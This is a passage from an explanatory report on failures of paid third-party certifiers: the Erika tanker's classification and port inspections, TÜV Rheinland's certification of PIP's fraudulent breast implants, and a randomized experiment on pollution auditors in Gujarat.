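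According to the IOPC Funds (2019), which compensate victims of oil spills, the Court of Cassation upheld the convictions of RINA, Total, the owner's representative and Panship's president. The courts awarded €203.8 million in damages, and RINA paid €35.8 million to claimants, according to the transport insurer ITIC. La Mattina criticises the judges for trying to make more parties pay without fully examining whether RINA's conduct had caused the accident.

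Total's conviction arose from a voluntary check. Oil companies inspect tankers before chartering them, a practice called *vetting*. According to the CMI Database, a collection of maritime law cases, the court found that proper vetting under Total's own rules would have revealed that the ship was unfit for Atlantic storms. The ruling gives oil companies a reason to inspect carefully, but it may also discourage them from inspecting at all.

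Another tanker, the Prestige, sank off Spain in 2002. It was registered in the Bahamas, and the American Bureau of Shipping had certified it. Spain sued the society in New York, where a court ruled in 2008 that the convention protected classification societies. The French court later accepted the same general rule but made RINA pay because it had been reckless. A society therefore can't easily predict what a bad certificate will cost it, and any payment may come more than ten years later, which makes the penalty a weaker deterrent.

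### Inspection by the countries that ships visit

Under *port state control*, a country's inspectors can board foreign ships in its harbours, look for faults and detain a ship until its owner fixes them, so the country does not have to rely on foreign certificates. These inspections check the work of both the flag state and the classification society. The port state chooses and pays its own inspectors, and it has a reason to find faults because an unsafe ship could damage its coast.

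In Europe and Canada, maritime authorities coordinate these inspections through the Paris Memorandum of Understanding (Paris MoU). It has 28 members, including Malta, and suspended Russia in 2022. Members share their inspection results, so a ship that passes in one country may not be inspected in the next.

CPEM lists eight port inspections of the Erika between April 1996 and November 1999. Two led to detention, and inspectors noted corrosion in two. They never examined the internal structure thoroughly, because ships in port are usually loading or unloading, which makes the tanks hard to enter. In May 1998 inspectors in Norway found eleven faults and asked for the ship to be given priority for another inspection. A year later an inspector in Sardinia carried out an inspection recorded as "extended" but looked only at the certificates. Because the inspector reported no faults, the ship lost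 its priority and its risk score fell.

Oil companies had the same difficulty with access. Their inspectors examined the Erika seven times in its last year, often for ten hours or more, but relied on what the masters told them about the ballast tanks.

| Check on the Erika | Who paid | Did the inspectors examine the ballast tanks? |
|---|---|---|
| RINA's surveys | The owner | Yes, in 1998 and November 1999 |
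| Malta's flag state survey, May 1999 | The owner | Unknown: CPEM never received the report |
| Port state inspections | The port states | No |
| Vetting in the last year | The oil companies | No |

Of these checkers, only RINA is known to have gone into the tanks, and the shipowner was paying it. The checkers the owner was not paying did not see the corroded steel. None of the eight port inspections took place in France, which suffered the spill. France had pooled its inspections with its neighbours, so it depended on an official in Sardinia to help protect its coast.

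### Ranking the flags

The Paris MoU now uses a ship's risk to decide which ships to inspect. One factor is the record of its flag. The Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) places flags on a White, Grey or Black List according to their detentions over three years. The calculation treats detention in 7% of inspections as the acceptable limit and then allows for chance. With *N* inspections and *p* = 0.07, a flag goes on the Black List if its detentions exceed

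*Np* + 0.5 + 1.645 × √(*Np*(1 − *p*)).

A flag state goes on the White List if its detentions are below the same expression with both plus signs changed to minus signs. Malta had 3,637 inspections, so 7% would be about 255 detentions. Allowing for chance lowers the White List limit to 229, and Malta had 101.

| Flag | Inspections, 2023–2025 | Detentions | Detention rate | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|
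| Malta | 3,637 | 101 | 2.8% | White |
| Liberia | 6,319 | 276 | 4.4% | White |
| Panama | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% | White |
| Tunisia | 31 | 5 | 16.1% | Grey |
| Saint Kitts and Nevis | 372 | 42 | 11.3% | Black |
| Comoros | 254 | 59 | 23.2% | Black |
| Cameroon | 138 | 44 | 31.9% | Black |

The allowance for chance helps small registries. Tunisia has a higher detention rate than Saint Kitts and Nevis but a better ranking, because its five detentions could be bad luck. Flags with fewer than 30 inspections do not appear on the lists. The limit is also lenient for large flags. Panama is on the White List even though its detention rate is above the average for all ships.

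The ranking gives registries a commercial reason to be strict. A ship can qualify as low-risk, and so be inspected less often, only if its flag is on the White List and has been audited by the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency. Owners of good ships save time in port by choosing such a flag. Malta and Liberia both run open registries, so dependence on fees evidently doesn't always lead to a bad record.

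In 2025, Paris MoU inspectors carried out 16,474 inspections, found faults in 9,879 of them and detained the ship in 688. They also banned 19 ships from the region's ports. Repeated detentions were the most common reason for bans over the last three years. The detention rate was 4.18%, up from 2.94% in 2020 but not far above the roughly 3.9% of 2016 and 2017. The Paris MoU worries that standards are slipping, but a higher rate could also mean that inspectors are getting better at choosing which ships to inspect.

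### Do port inspections make ships safer?

It is easier to show that inspectors find faults than that they prevent accidents. The Tokyo MOU, which coordinates inspections in the Asia-Pacific region, claims success on accidents too, citing a falling casualty rate that is strongly correlated with its detention rate, according to World Ports' *Tokyo MoU releases their PSC Annual Report for 2025*. But the Tokyo MOU is assessing its own work, and the correlation could have other explanations. Accidents and detentions would both fall if owners replaced old ships for commercial reasons. Rules on ship design also changed. Celtic Countries' *Erika oil spill in Brittany could set legal precedent* reports that the European Union banned single-hull tankers from carrying heavy fuel oil in its waters after the Erika and Prestige oil spills.

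Detention rates are also difficult to compare between regions. In the Black Sea the rate reached 9.07% in 2025, according to IIMS's *Black Sea MoU publishes Port State Control Annual Report 2025*. That is more than twice the Paris MoU's figure, but the difference could reflect worse ships, stricter inspectors or a different choice of ships to inspect.

### The defence of classification societies

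The Paris MoU also ranks classification societies, counting only detentions for faults it considers the society's responsibility. Between 2023 and 2025, Norway-based DNV had 26 such detentions in 18,350 inspections, Lloyd's Register had 25 in 11,729, and RINA had 25 in 6,878. All three were in the top category. Only three listed societies were in the low category, and none were in the very low one. If owners' fees generally bought lenient surveys, the large societies would probably have worse records.

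Reputation may be one reason a classification society is strict with the owners who pay it. A society's certificate is worth little to an owner if insurers, charterers and port inspectors distrust it. A large society also has many other clients to lose if it protects a bad one, as DeAngelo argued about accountants. To stop owners from changing society to escape repairs, the leading societies require the new society to accept the old one's outstanding recommendations and report back on them. RINA's harsh first report on the Erika and its advice to suspend Panship show that a society can criticise its paying clients.

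However, the ranking depends on port inspections, which rarely cover the inside of a tank, so the corrosion that sank the Erika would probably not have counted against RINA until the ship broke up. Fault rates also vary within the top category. In 2025 the Paris MoU attributed 46 serious faults to RINA across 23,909 certificates, about ten times DNV's rate. RINA remains one of the largest societies, perhaps because it improved after the Erika, or because owners cared less about its conviction than the reputation argument predicts.

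Concern for its reputation also does little to keep a classification society strict when its customers want an easy pass. The Paris MoU groups together societies that are too small or obscure to list separately. In 342 inspections of ships classed by these societies, inspectors blamed the society for 35 detentions, or about 10%.

### Ships outside the system

Port inspectors can only check ships that enter port. The Paris MoU reports that substandard ships now pass through its members' coastal waters without stopping. Many tankers carrying Russian or Iranian oil also hide their ownership or switch flags to avoid sanctions.

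Governments have pressed registries to expel these ships. Panama and others removed hundreds, according to RUSI's *Is the Shadow Fleet Rallying ‘Round the Russian Flag?*, but the use of false flags then rose sharply. A falsely flagged ship claims a registration that a country never granted, or one from a registry that does not legally exist. The Maritime Executive's *False Flag Ops Continue to Grow in Avoidance of Sanctions* (2026) reports that the IMO's list of such ships grew from 470 at the end of 2025 to 580 by mid-2026. Windward, which sells ship-tracking data, identified 22 fraudulent registries. One operator had promoted a registry for an uninhabited Pacific island. In the second quarter of 2026, Windward tracked 275 tankers using fraudulent registries, and it calculates that about 90% of tankers with fraudulent registrations are under Western sanctions.

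No flag state is carrying out the checks that the treaties require on these ships, and many have no classification society either. The IMO found no recognised society for 356 of 529 falsely flagged ships, according to an early 2026 IMO note cited in a company blog post, AIS Vessel Tracker's *IMO identifies 529 vessels flying false flags as registry fraud surges* (2026). An old tanker could therefore carry oil past Brittany today with even less scrutiny than the Erika received.

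Western governments have begun to board such tankers at sea, treating them as stateless. gCaptain (2026) reports nine interceptions in just over eight weeks. Forty tankers switched to the Russian flag after the boardings began in December 2025. They now have a real flag state again, but Russia has a strong interest in keeping their oil moving.

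## Europe's product certifiers and the PIP breast implants

In the European Union, a breast implant can go on sale only after a *notified body* has examined the manufacturer's work. A notified body is a certifier, usually a private firm, that a member state has approved. The manufacturer chooses and pays it. From 2002 to 2010, the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled many of its breast implants with industrial silicone while the German notified body TÜV Rheinland kept renewing PIP's certificates.

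### From legal requirement to CE mark

PIP worked under a 1993 directive on medical devices. The EU replaced that directive with a stricter regulation in 2017 but kept the same basic steps. The EU also uses notified bodies for other products, including some AI systems.

1. EU law sets the requirements for a device and sorts devices into classes by risk.
2. A member state approves a notified body, tells the Commission and the other member states, and supervises the body from then on.
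3. The manufacturer hires a notified body, which may be in another member state.
4. The notified body examines the manufacturer's quality system, meaning its procedures for designing, making and inspecting the device. For the riskiest devices it also examines the design file.
5. If the notified body is satisfied, the manufacturer declares that the device meets the law and puts the CE mark on it. It can then sell the device throughout the EU.
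6. The notified body returns for periodic audits, and national authorities look out for faulty devices on the market.

The EU relies on national governments to supervise the certifiers, and on the certifiers to check the manufacturers. PIP's certifier, TÜV Rheinland, added another layer of delegation by subcontracting the audits to a French sister company. The European Commission's *Implementation of the Joint Plan for Immediate Actions* (2014), a staff paper on the reforms after the scandal, found signs that member states differed significantly in how they approved and supervised certifiers. The certifiers also differed in how thoroughly they examined products. Because one certificate gave access to the whole EU market, a patient in a strict country could receive an implant that a lax certifier elsewhere had approved.

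### The missing silicone

PIP hired TÜV Rheinland in 1997. According to a 2023 ruling by France's high court, the Cour de cassation (*Pourvoi n° 21-14.843*), TÜV Rheinland approved PIP's quality system that October and renewed its approval in 2002, 2004 and 2007. In 2003 the EU moved breast implants into the highest risk class, so PIP also had to submit its design file. It did so on 25 February 2004, and TÜV Rheinland certified the design nineteen days later.

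The file named a silicone gel made by the American company NuSil. French criminal investigators later established that PIP had been using a different gel since October 2002. The stricter risk class had given TÜV Rheinland this additional file to examine, but the implants PIP was making often did not match it.

TÜV Rheinland always announced its visits. Before each one, PIP switched production to the approved gel and hid every trace of the unapproved gel, according to *Urteil VII ZR 151/18* (2020), a judgment of Germany's Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof). PIP did the same before inspections by the French authorities, so it also deceived public inspectors, whom it did not pay.

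PIP deleted its purchases of the unapproved gel from its computer records but did not invent purchases of NuSil gel to replace them. The records therefore showed NuSil purchases falling sharply from 2002 and stopping in 2004. That year PIP made about 20,000 of the implants, as many as in the previous three years together. TÜV Rheinland's auditors checked the purchasing department in November 2004 and at later audits up to February 2009, but they did not follow up the mismatch between purchases and production. Certifiers told the criminal investigators that checking the supply of raw materials was one of the first steps in such an audit.

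TÜV Rheinland argued in court that the comparison was harder than it sounds, because an auditor would have had to pick out the NuSil gel from many other raw materials, separate these implants from PIP's other products, and allow for old stock and cancelled orders. It saw no reason to do this without a sign of trouble. It also cited a French government report that PIP's implants had ruptured at a cumulative rate of about 0.04% from 2002 to 2007, in line with other makers' implants. But old stock is a poor explanation for 20,000 implants when purchases had been falling for two years. The appeal court thought simply asking NuSil how much gel it had delivered would have settled the matter.

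TÜV Rheinland gave false assurance, but the reason is less clear. Its auditors could read purchase records, and the directive allowed them to arrive unannounced, so a lack of capacity explains little. A lack of incentive is plausible, because a certifier that visits unannounced may lose clients to one that gives notice. However, the French court faulted TÜV Rheinland for a lack of vigilance and did not find that it had protected a client. Certifiers across Europe also normally announced their visits at the time.

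### How the fraud came to light

Nobody was testing the implants in a laboratory, so the authorities learned of the fraud only because implants burst. Health workers reported ruptures to the French regulator, AFSSAPS, which noticed that PIP's implants were failing unusually often. Its inspectors visited PIP on 16 and 17 March 2010 and found that many implants contained a different gel from the one in the file. AFSSAPS recalled the implants on 29 March, and PIP went into liquidation the next day. The European Commission thought that better reporting by health workers and patients could have exposed the fraud sooner.

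The Commission estimated that up to 400,000 women worldwide had received PIP's silicone implants, including about 40,000 in the United Kingdom, 30,000 in France and 18,500 in Spain. The number who received the unapproved gel is probably lower, because PIP did not use it in every implant. France advised women to have the implants removed as a precaution, while some other countries recommended only close monitoring. In 2014 an EU scientific committee found no convincing medical evidence for removing intact implants.

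French courts convicted PIP's managers of fraud. According to Swissinfo's *Tribunal francés dicta indemnizaciones para 371 mujeres por implantes mamarios defectuosos*, the company's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, received a four-year prison sentence in 2016. Because PIP had no money left, many women sought compensation from its certifier.

### The Schmitt ruling

Elisabeth Schmitt, who had received PIP implants in Germany in 2008, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that checking PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have shown that the company was not using an approved gel. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU's highest court what the directive required of a notified body.

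In *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read a manufacturer's business records. But if evidence suggested that a device might break the rules, the notified body had to take every step necessary to fulfil its obligations. The court also held that notified bodies take part in the certification procedure to protect patients. It left national law to decide when a careless notified body must compensate them, which returned the question of direct liability to the national courts (Palmer and Campbell, 2017, *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*).

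The ruling is hard to apply to a case like PIP's. A notified body did not have to examine the purchase records until it had evidence of a problem, but here the evidence was in the purchase records. The Cour de cassation could avoid this problem because TÜV Rheinland's auditors had checked the purchasing department. It accepted that the mismatch was evidence that required an unannounced visit. Such a visit would have exposed the fraud, since PIP's employees hid the gel only when they knew auditors were coming. On this reasoning, a certifier that never looked at the purchases might have had a better defence than one that looked carelessly. Total's conviction over the Erika created a similar problem for oil companies that inspect tankers voluntarily.

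### Different answers in France and Germany

French courts disagreed about whether TÜV Rheinland was liable. In 2013 a commercial court in Toulon held the company liable whether or not PIP had deceived it, according to the National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*. An appeal court cleared the company in July 2015, so hundreds of women had to repay the damages they had received, according to Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015). The Cour de cassation overturned that decision in 2018.

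In 2021 the appeal courts disagreed again. The court in Aix-en-Provence found TÜV Rheinland liable and ordered it to pay €3,000 each to more than 13,000 women, according to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021). That comes to at least €39 million. The Paris appeal court found the company partly liable but rejected many of the claims. TÜV Rheinland's lawyer, quoted by Le Quotidien du Médecin, said the Paris ruling contradicted one by the Versailles appeal court four months earlier.

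The Cour de cassation confirmed in May 2023 that TÜV Rheinland had been at fault, but it cancelled the Aix appeal court's award. That court had made the company pay for implants certified from April 2001, before the fraud began, so a court in Lyon had to reconsider the damages. In January 2026 a Toulon court ordered final payments of €6,000 to €47,000 to each of 371 women, Swissinfo reports. Their lawyer called it the first of a series of such decisions he expects over the next two years.

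Before Schmitt reached the EU court, every German court that had ruled on the PIP cases had rejected claims against TÜV Rheinland. The Bundesgerichtshof reopened the question in 2020, in a case brought by a health insurer seeking €50,287 for further operations on 26 women. The court held that the women had no claim under TÜV Rheinland's contract with PIP, because PIP had signed it to gain access to the market, not to protect patients. But it held that they might have a claim in tort, the law on wrongful harm, because the rules on medical devices are meant to protect patients. It sent the case back to the court in Nuremberg without deciding whether TÜV Rheinland had been careless.

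In its statement *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023), TÜV Rheinland calls PIP's fraud large-scale and "particularly sophisticated" and points out that the French criminal courts treated the certifier as one of the victims. This is compatible with the finding of fault, because the certifier had access to figures that contradicted the lie PIP told it.

As in the Erika case, compensation has probably been too slow and unpredictable to make certifiers much more careful. According to the French courts, TÜV Rheinland should have noticed the mismatch at an audit 21 years before the Toulon payments.

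### Checking the certifiers

In February 2012 the Commission and the member states agreed on a plan to tighten controls without waiting for a new law. Member states began by reviewing their own notified bodies. By the end of the year, nearly all the states with notified bodies for high-risk devices had confirmed those bodies' approvals, although at least eight countries demanded corrections or limited what a body could certify.

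Joint assessments, in which officials from other countries and the Commission joined the national authority, began in early 2013. The European Commission counted 25 voluntary ones in 23 countries by November 2014. The staff paper, published while they were still under way, reports that every assessment so far had found between 5 and 20 breaches of the requirements, and that at least one breach was major in about half the countries. Some notified bodies faced suspension or had to reassess all the certificates they had issued, and one lost its approval entirely.

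These results suggest national authorities had been too lenient with their own certifiers. Foreign experts have less reason to protect a local firm and may bring skills that a small authority lacks. At least one joint assessment also led a member state to improve the capacity and competence of its supervising authority. But the comparison is imperfect, because a thorough audit will find minor faults in almost any organisation.

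In September 2013 the Commission made joint assessments compulsory before a member state could approve a notified body or renew its approval. One of the first five assessments ended in the rejection of a new applicant. The 2017 Regulation keeps the procedure. According to the text reproduced by MedDeviceGuide, a national authority reviews an application and sends its preliminary report to the Commission, which has 14 days to appoint a joint team, normally of three experts.

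### Unannounced audits

The Commission also recommended that notified bodies make random unannounced visits to factories and check samples of what they find. If a manufacturer could profit by substituting a raw material, the auditor should compare the amount purchased with the number of finished products. This comparison would have exposed PIP in 2004. The Commission also recommended rotating auditors so that they do not grow too close to a client.

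Notified bodies had been slow to use their existing power to make unannounced visits. Of 22 that the joint teams assessed between February 2013 and February 2014, only five had made one. Another 14 had reserved the right to, for example in their contracts with manufacturers, but had never used it. About half the member states had asked for such visits by autumn 2012, while others preferred to wait for the Commission's recommendation.

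The recommendation seems to have helped. At meetings in Brussels in April 2014, all 42 notified bodies present reported that they had procedures for unannounced audits or were finalizing such procedures, and most said they had begun trials or real audits. One likely reason is that a certifier risks losing fewer clients over surprise visits when its rivals make them too. These were self-reports, however, and a procedure does not guarantee frequent visits.

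The reforms did less to ensure that anyone checked the certifiers' work. Many member states admitted that they lacked the resources to look for faulty devices and acted only after something went wrong. When national authorities tried to organise a joint inspection project, only ten countries responded and six produced full reports. Data protection rules also still barred notified bodies from the EU's incident database. Most member states instead told them to require manufacturers by contract to pass on incident reports, which a dishonest manufacturer could withhold.

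### The supply of certifiers

Stricter demands can also reduce the number of certifiers. Better-qualified staff cost more, and unannounced visits take time that auditors could have spent on other clients, so some firms may decide the work is no longer profitable. If the remaining certifiers cannot keep up, lawmakers must either let certificates lapse, which takes useful devices off the market, or extend certificates issued under the weaker rules.

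The move to the new laws shows how this can happen. Notified bodies had to apply for approval again under both the 2017 regulation on devices, whose start the EU postponed to May 2021, and a companion regulation on diagnostic tests. By early 2020, only 10 of the 20 existing notified bodies for diagnostic tests had applied, according to RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation. Three bodies had received approval, almost three years after the EU adopted the regulation.

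The certifiers' reluctance was part of the problem, but the procedure that made approvals more trustworthy also took a long time and needed expert assessors. Assessment teams had completed just seven on-site visits under the diagnostics regulation in 2018 and 2019, and 24 notified bodies had submitted plans to correct faults under one or both of the new laws.

The number of approved bodies has since grown. Gesundheit Österreich (2025), an Austrian public health institute that surveys notified bodies for the Commission, counted 51 with approval under one or both regulations in November 2024, and its later survey counted 53. The 42 bodies that attended the Brussels meetings in 2014 are only a minimum for the earlier total, so it is unclear from these figures whether Europe now has more notified bodies or fewer.

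The number of certifiers is also a poor measure of how much work they can do. If ten of 20 equally busy certifiers leave, the other ten must double their output to keep the total number of certificates unchanged. If the ten that leave had issued only 10% of the certificates, the others need to issue about 11% more. Even if none leave, the supply of certificates falls if each examination takes longer and the certifiers do not hire more staff.

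Defenders of the reforms can reply that the certifiers lost were the weak ones. The European Commission says joint assessments help ensure that only "well-functioning, properly-resourced and appropriately-staffed" bodies remain authorised. Two cases support this view: the body that lost its approval after a joint assessment, and the applicant that failed one. Losing a certifier that passes everything does not reduce safety, because its certificates are worthless.

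But several other notified bodies stopped work in 2013 before anyone had announced a joint assessment of them. They may have expected to fail, or been competent small firms that could not afford the extra work. The same two explanations are possible for the diagnostics certifiers that had not applied by early 2020. A fair test would compare how often devices proved faulty among those certified by the bodies that left and those certified by the bodies that stayed.

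The PIP case also shows the limits of removing weak certifiers. The joint assessments most often found problems with evidence of staff qualifications, reviews of clinical data and the sampling of technical files. TÜV Rheinland might have done well on all three and still missed the fraud, because its auditors announced their visits and did not question the purchase records. Unannounced audits address that weakness more directly, but they leave the certifier financially dependent on the manufacturer, and the 2017 Regulation still allows manufacturers to choose and pay their notified bodies.

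## Pollution auditors in Gujarat: an experiment on who pays

In 2009 four economists and the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India, began an experiment to learn what happens when companies no longer choose and pay their own auditors. They changed the audit rules for about half of 473 factories and kept the old rules for the rest. Independent engineers then measured the same pollutants as the auditors, which showed how often the auditors' figures were false. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that auditors under the new rules gave far fewer false passes, and that those factories then polluted less.

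### The old audit rules

Gujarat has about 5% of India's population but 19% of its manufacturing output, and three of the country's five most polluted rivers. The Gujarat Pollution Control Board enforces pollution limits at about 20,000 plants. Its inspections seemed to be failing, so in 1996 the Gujarat High Court also required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. Engineering colleges audited the most polluting class of plants, and private firms audited the next most polluting class. The experiment covered only plants that used private firms.

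An audit team visited a plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and the Board. As safeguards, the court required each team to have four members with relevant degrees and to renew its certification every two years, and it barred firms from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row. The Board could strike off an auditor for inaccurate reports, and it could close a plant or cut off its water and electricity.

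The prices suggested that many audits were not real. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a plant could buy a report for 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300). Among plants that stayed under the old rules, those that disclosed a payment had paid about 24,000 rupees on average. A full audit of a textile plant, with three visits and laboratory tests, cost about 40,000 rupees. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a longer report to one of the researchers' funders, adds that many of the most reputable auditors had cut back or closed their audit business, saying they could not produce accurate reports at a profit.

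The Board thought the reports were unreliable and reviewed them mostly as a formality. An association of dye manufacturers then asked the High Court to scrap the audits, partly because the Board was not following them up. The court refused. According to TaxGuru, an Indian legal news site, it ordered the Board to act on the reports and not leave the data unused in its archives.

### How the experiment worked

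The researchers started from the Board's list of 2,771 small and medium-sized plants with high pollution potential. They picked 633 that probably had to submit audits, all around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities, and randomly assigned half to the new rules. Removing plants that turned out to be exempt left 233 under the new rules and 240 under the old ones. Most were textile factories. The two groups were similar in size, fuel, wastewater and past penalties, but fewer plants under the new rules had a bag filter, which removes dust from smoke. About 30% of the plants in each group submitted no audit in a given year, often claiming to be exempt.

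The new rules ran for two years and had four parts:

- *Random assignment.* The researchers drew each plant's auditor by lot from certified firms that had volunteered. The plant could not replace a strict auditor with a lenient one, so honesty no longer cost the auditor a client.
- *A fixed fee from a central pool.* Auditors received 45,000 rupees (about $900) per plant, whatever they reported. The researchers had raised the money for the study and set the fee to cover a full set of measurements plus a small profit.
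- *Random back-checks.* Staff from engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. They measured the same pollutants at the same points in the plant. The colleges did not compete with the auditors for these clients.
- *Pay for accuracy.* In the second year, the least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500. The average was still 45,000.

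The researchers scored an auditor's accuracy on each pollutant by subtracting the back-check reading from the auditor's reading and dividing by the standard deviation of the back-check readings (a measure of how widely they vary). A perfect match scored zero. For example, biochemical oxygen demand, a measure of organic waste in water, had a legal limit of 30 milligrams per litre and a standard deviation of 203 at plants whose wastewater received no further treatment. An auditor who reported 29 where the back-check found 191 would score (29 − 191) / 203, or about −0.8. The researchers averaged the scores for water pollutants and air pollutants separately, then averaged those two figures.

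The parts were meant to support one another. If auditors received a higher fee but nobody checked their work, a plant could still bribe them for a pass. If back-checks were the only change, audit firms would still depend on plants to rehire them, so they would still benefit from a reputation for leniency. If the authority assigned auditors but kept the old fee, they could not afford to take the measurements.

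### False passes

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked plants under the old rules, without telling the auditors that this might happen. The clearest results were for suspended particulate matter, the soot and dust in chimney gases, which had a limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. These plants' auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit, but the back-checks found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it.

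Readings could cluster just below the limit for innocent reasons. A plant might clean its smoke just enough to pass, or the government might have chosen a limit that most plants already met. In either case the back-check readings would have clustered there too, but only 19% of them did. The back-checks also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. Auditors seem to have often written down a narrow pass without measuring, even for plants that would have passed easily.

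| Result in the second year | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check particulate readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Excess of passes in audits over back-checks, all pollutants | 28.8 percentage points | 5.4 percentage points |
| Average under-reporting, all pollutants | 0.30 standard deviations | 0.09 standard deviations |

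The new rules therefore removed about 80% of the false passes. The auditors may not have caused all of the gap under the old rules. Plants knew when the auditor was coming but not when a back-check would happen, so some may have switched on their filters just for the audit, as PIP switched gels before TÜV Rheinland's visits. But plants under the new rules also knew their audit dates, and their gap was much smaller.

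Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both sets of rules at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself and found that it reported readings within the limit about 18 percentage points less often at plants under the new rules. The improvement therefore did not depend on better auditors volunteering for the experiment. The comparison also shows that the false passes were mainly an incentive failure, since each firm had the same staff and skills at both kinds of plant. The old fee was often too low for a full audit, but this apparent capacity failure also came from incentives, because plants were shopping for a pass and an auditor who skipped the laboratory tests could offer the lowest price.

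### What happened to pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers surveyed pollution at 408 plants to see whether the new rules had changed what plants did. To isolate the effect of the audits, they left out plants that were also receiving extra government inspections in a parallel experiment. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by the economists' research network, reports a 28% fall. Most of the fall was in water pollution. The fall in air pollution was smaller and could have been due to chance.

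The share of readings within the legal limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could have been chance. The dirtiest plants made most of the pollution cuts, and many were still above the limit afterwards. This fits the Board's practice of keeping its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity at about 10% of the plants, so plants had good reason to fear an honest report.

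The size of the fall depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the estimated fall shrank from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. They defend the larger estimate on the grounds that these plants had records of violations and that other samples from them were also far above average.

In their report to the funder, Duflo and colleagues estimated that the new system cost an extra $580 per plant per year, including $180 for back-checks. They valued the fall in pollution at $7,275 per plant, based on what China and Colombia charge polluters. But they considered both estimates too uncertain to rule out a net benefit of zero.

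### Which part of the reform worked

The experiment can't show how much each part contributed, because every plant under the new rules got the whole package. There were too few plants to test the parts separately. The effect of who paid the auditors also can't be separated from the effect of how much they were paid, since the average fee nearly doubled when payment came from the central pool rather than from the plants.

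Pay for accuracy began a year after the other new rules, which provides some evidence of its separate effect. At the start of the second year, reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations under the new rules, while reports under the old rules stayed flat. The bonus is a plausible cause, but the researchers also drew a new set of auditors that month, which could have contributed. Auditors had been reporting more pollution under the new rules since the first season, so at least some of the improvement did not require the bonus.

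The evidence on back-checks is weaker. Late in the experiment, auditors who had just been back-checked at one plant under the old rules began to report more accurately at other plants under those rules. Duflo and colleagues call this finding tentative, but it suggests auditors changed their behaviour once they realised someone might repeat their work. There is no similar evidence for random assignment or the central pool. An authority that adopts only one or two of the four parts can't assume it will get the same result.

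### Why extra inspections did less

If the Board could not trust private auditors, it could have sent more inspectors of its own. The same team tested this in Gujarat at the same time. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports that doubling the rate of inspection at randomly chosen plants raised compliance only slightly.

The team's earlier report to its funder gives preliminary figures for 961 plants. Recently retired Board staff carried out the extra visits, which raised the average from 1.4 inspections a year to 3.1. The Board cited plants with extra inspections for violations more than twice as often as the other plants, and threatened to close them nearly twice as often. But it cut off water or electricity at about the same rate in both groups. Pollution was about 0.1 standard deviations lower at the plants with extra inspections, a difference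 that could have been due to chance.

The researchers think the main problem was that the extra visits went to plants at random. When the Board chooses for itself, it visits half the plants less than once a year, but it may visit those it expects to be dirtiest ten times. Most of the randomly chosen plants were not dirty enough to face a serious penalty, so the inspectors sent more warning letters and the plants had little reason to change. In an earlier version of the same paper, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2014) estimate that an average inspection cost a plant about half as much in the group with extra visits as in the other group. In computer simulations for the 2018 version, inspections the Board chose itself cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

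The Board still had poor information about which plants were polluting, and the simulations suggest that better monitoring would reduce emissions. This may explain why honest audits seemed to do more than extra inspections. An audit covers a plant three times a year whether or not the Board suspects the plant, and the Board can learn from an honest one which plants to punish. However, the two experiments do not prove that audits work better, because the estimate for inspections is so imprecise that their true effect could be as large as the 0.21 standard deviations estimated for audits.

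The result for inspections also doesn't count against random back-checks. An inspector looking for polluters should go where pollution is most likely, but a false report in Gujarat usually looked normal because it showed a plant just inside the limit. An authority that back-checked only suspicious reports would have missed many of the false ones.

### What Gujarat kept

Gujarat adopted much of the reform. According to the International Initiative for Impact Evaluation (3ie), which helped fund the experiment, the Board approved changes in 2012 and issued a revised audit scheme in January 2015. The scheme cited the experiment and provided for random assignment, a set fee and back-checks by academic auditors. 3ie attributes the adoption to the Board's involvement from the start and to agreement among industry, auditors and officials that the old system was failing. Since March 2015, software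 has assigned auditors automatically, so neither auditors nor Board officials can choose who audits a plant.

It is less clear what happened to the central pool. J-PAL says plants pay a fixed cost for their audits but doesn't mention a pool. If plants pay their auditors directly, the set fee and random assignment still stop them from shopping around, but they can bribe an auditor more easily.

India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), examined 26 audit reports from 2017 to 2019. CAG's *Other important issues* (2022), a chapter of its review of air pollution control in Gujarat, confirms that the Board still assigned the auditors each year. But CAG found that data in the reports did not match the Board's own inspections or the plants' continuous monitors. Only six reports calculated the total amount of pollution a plant emitted, and five of those got it wrong. The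 Board did not raise the missing data with the auditors. The state government replied that its limits apply to the concentration of pollutants, not the total. CAG concluded that the scheme was not achieving its purpose.

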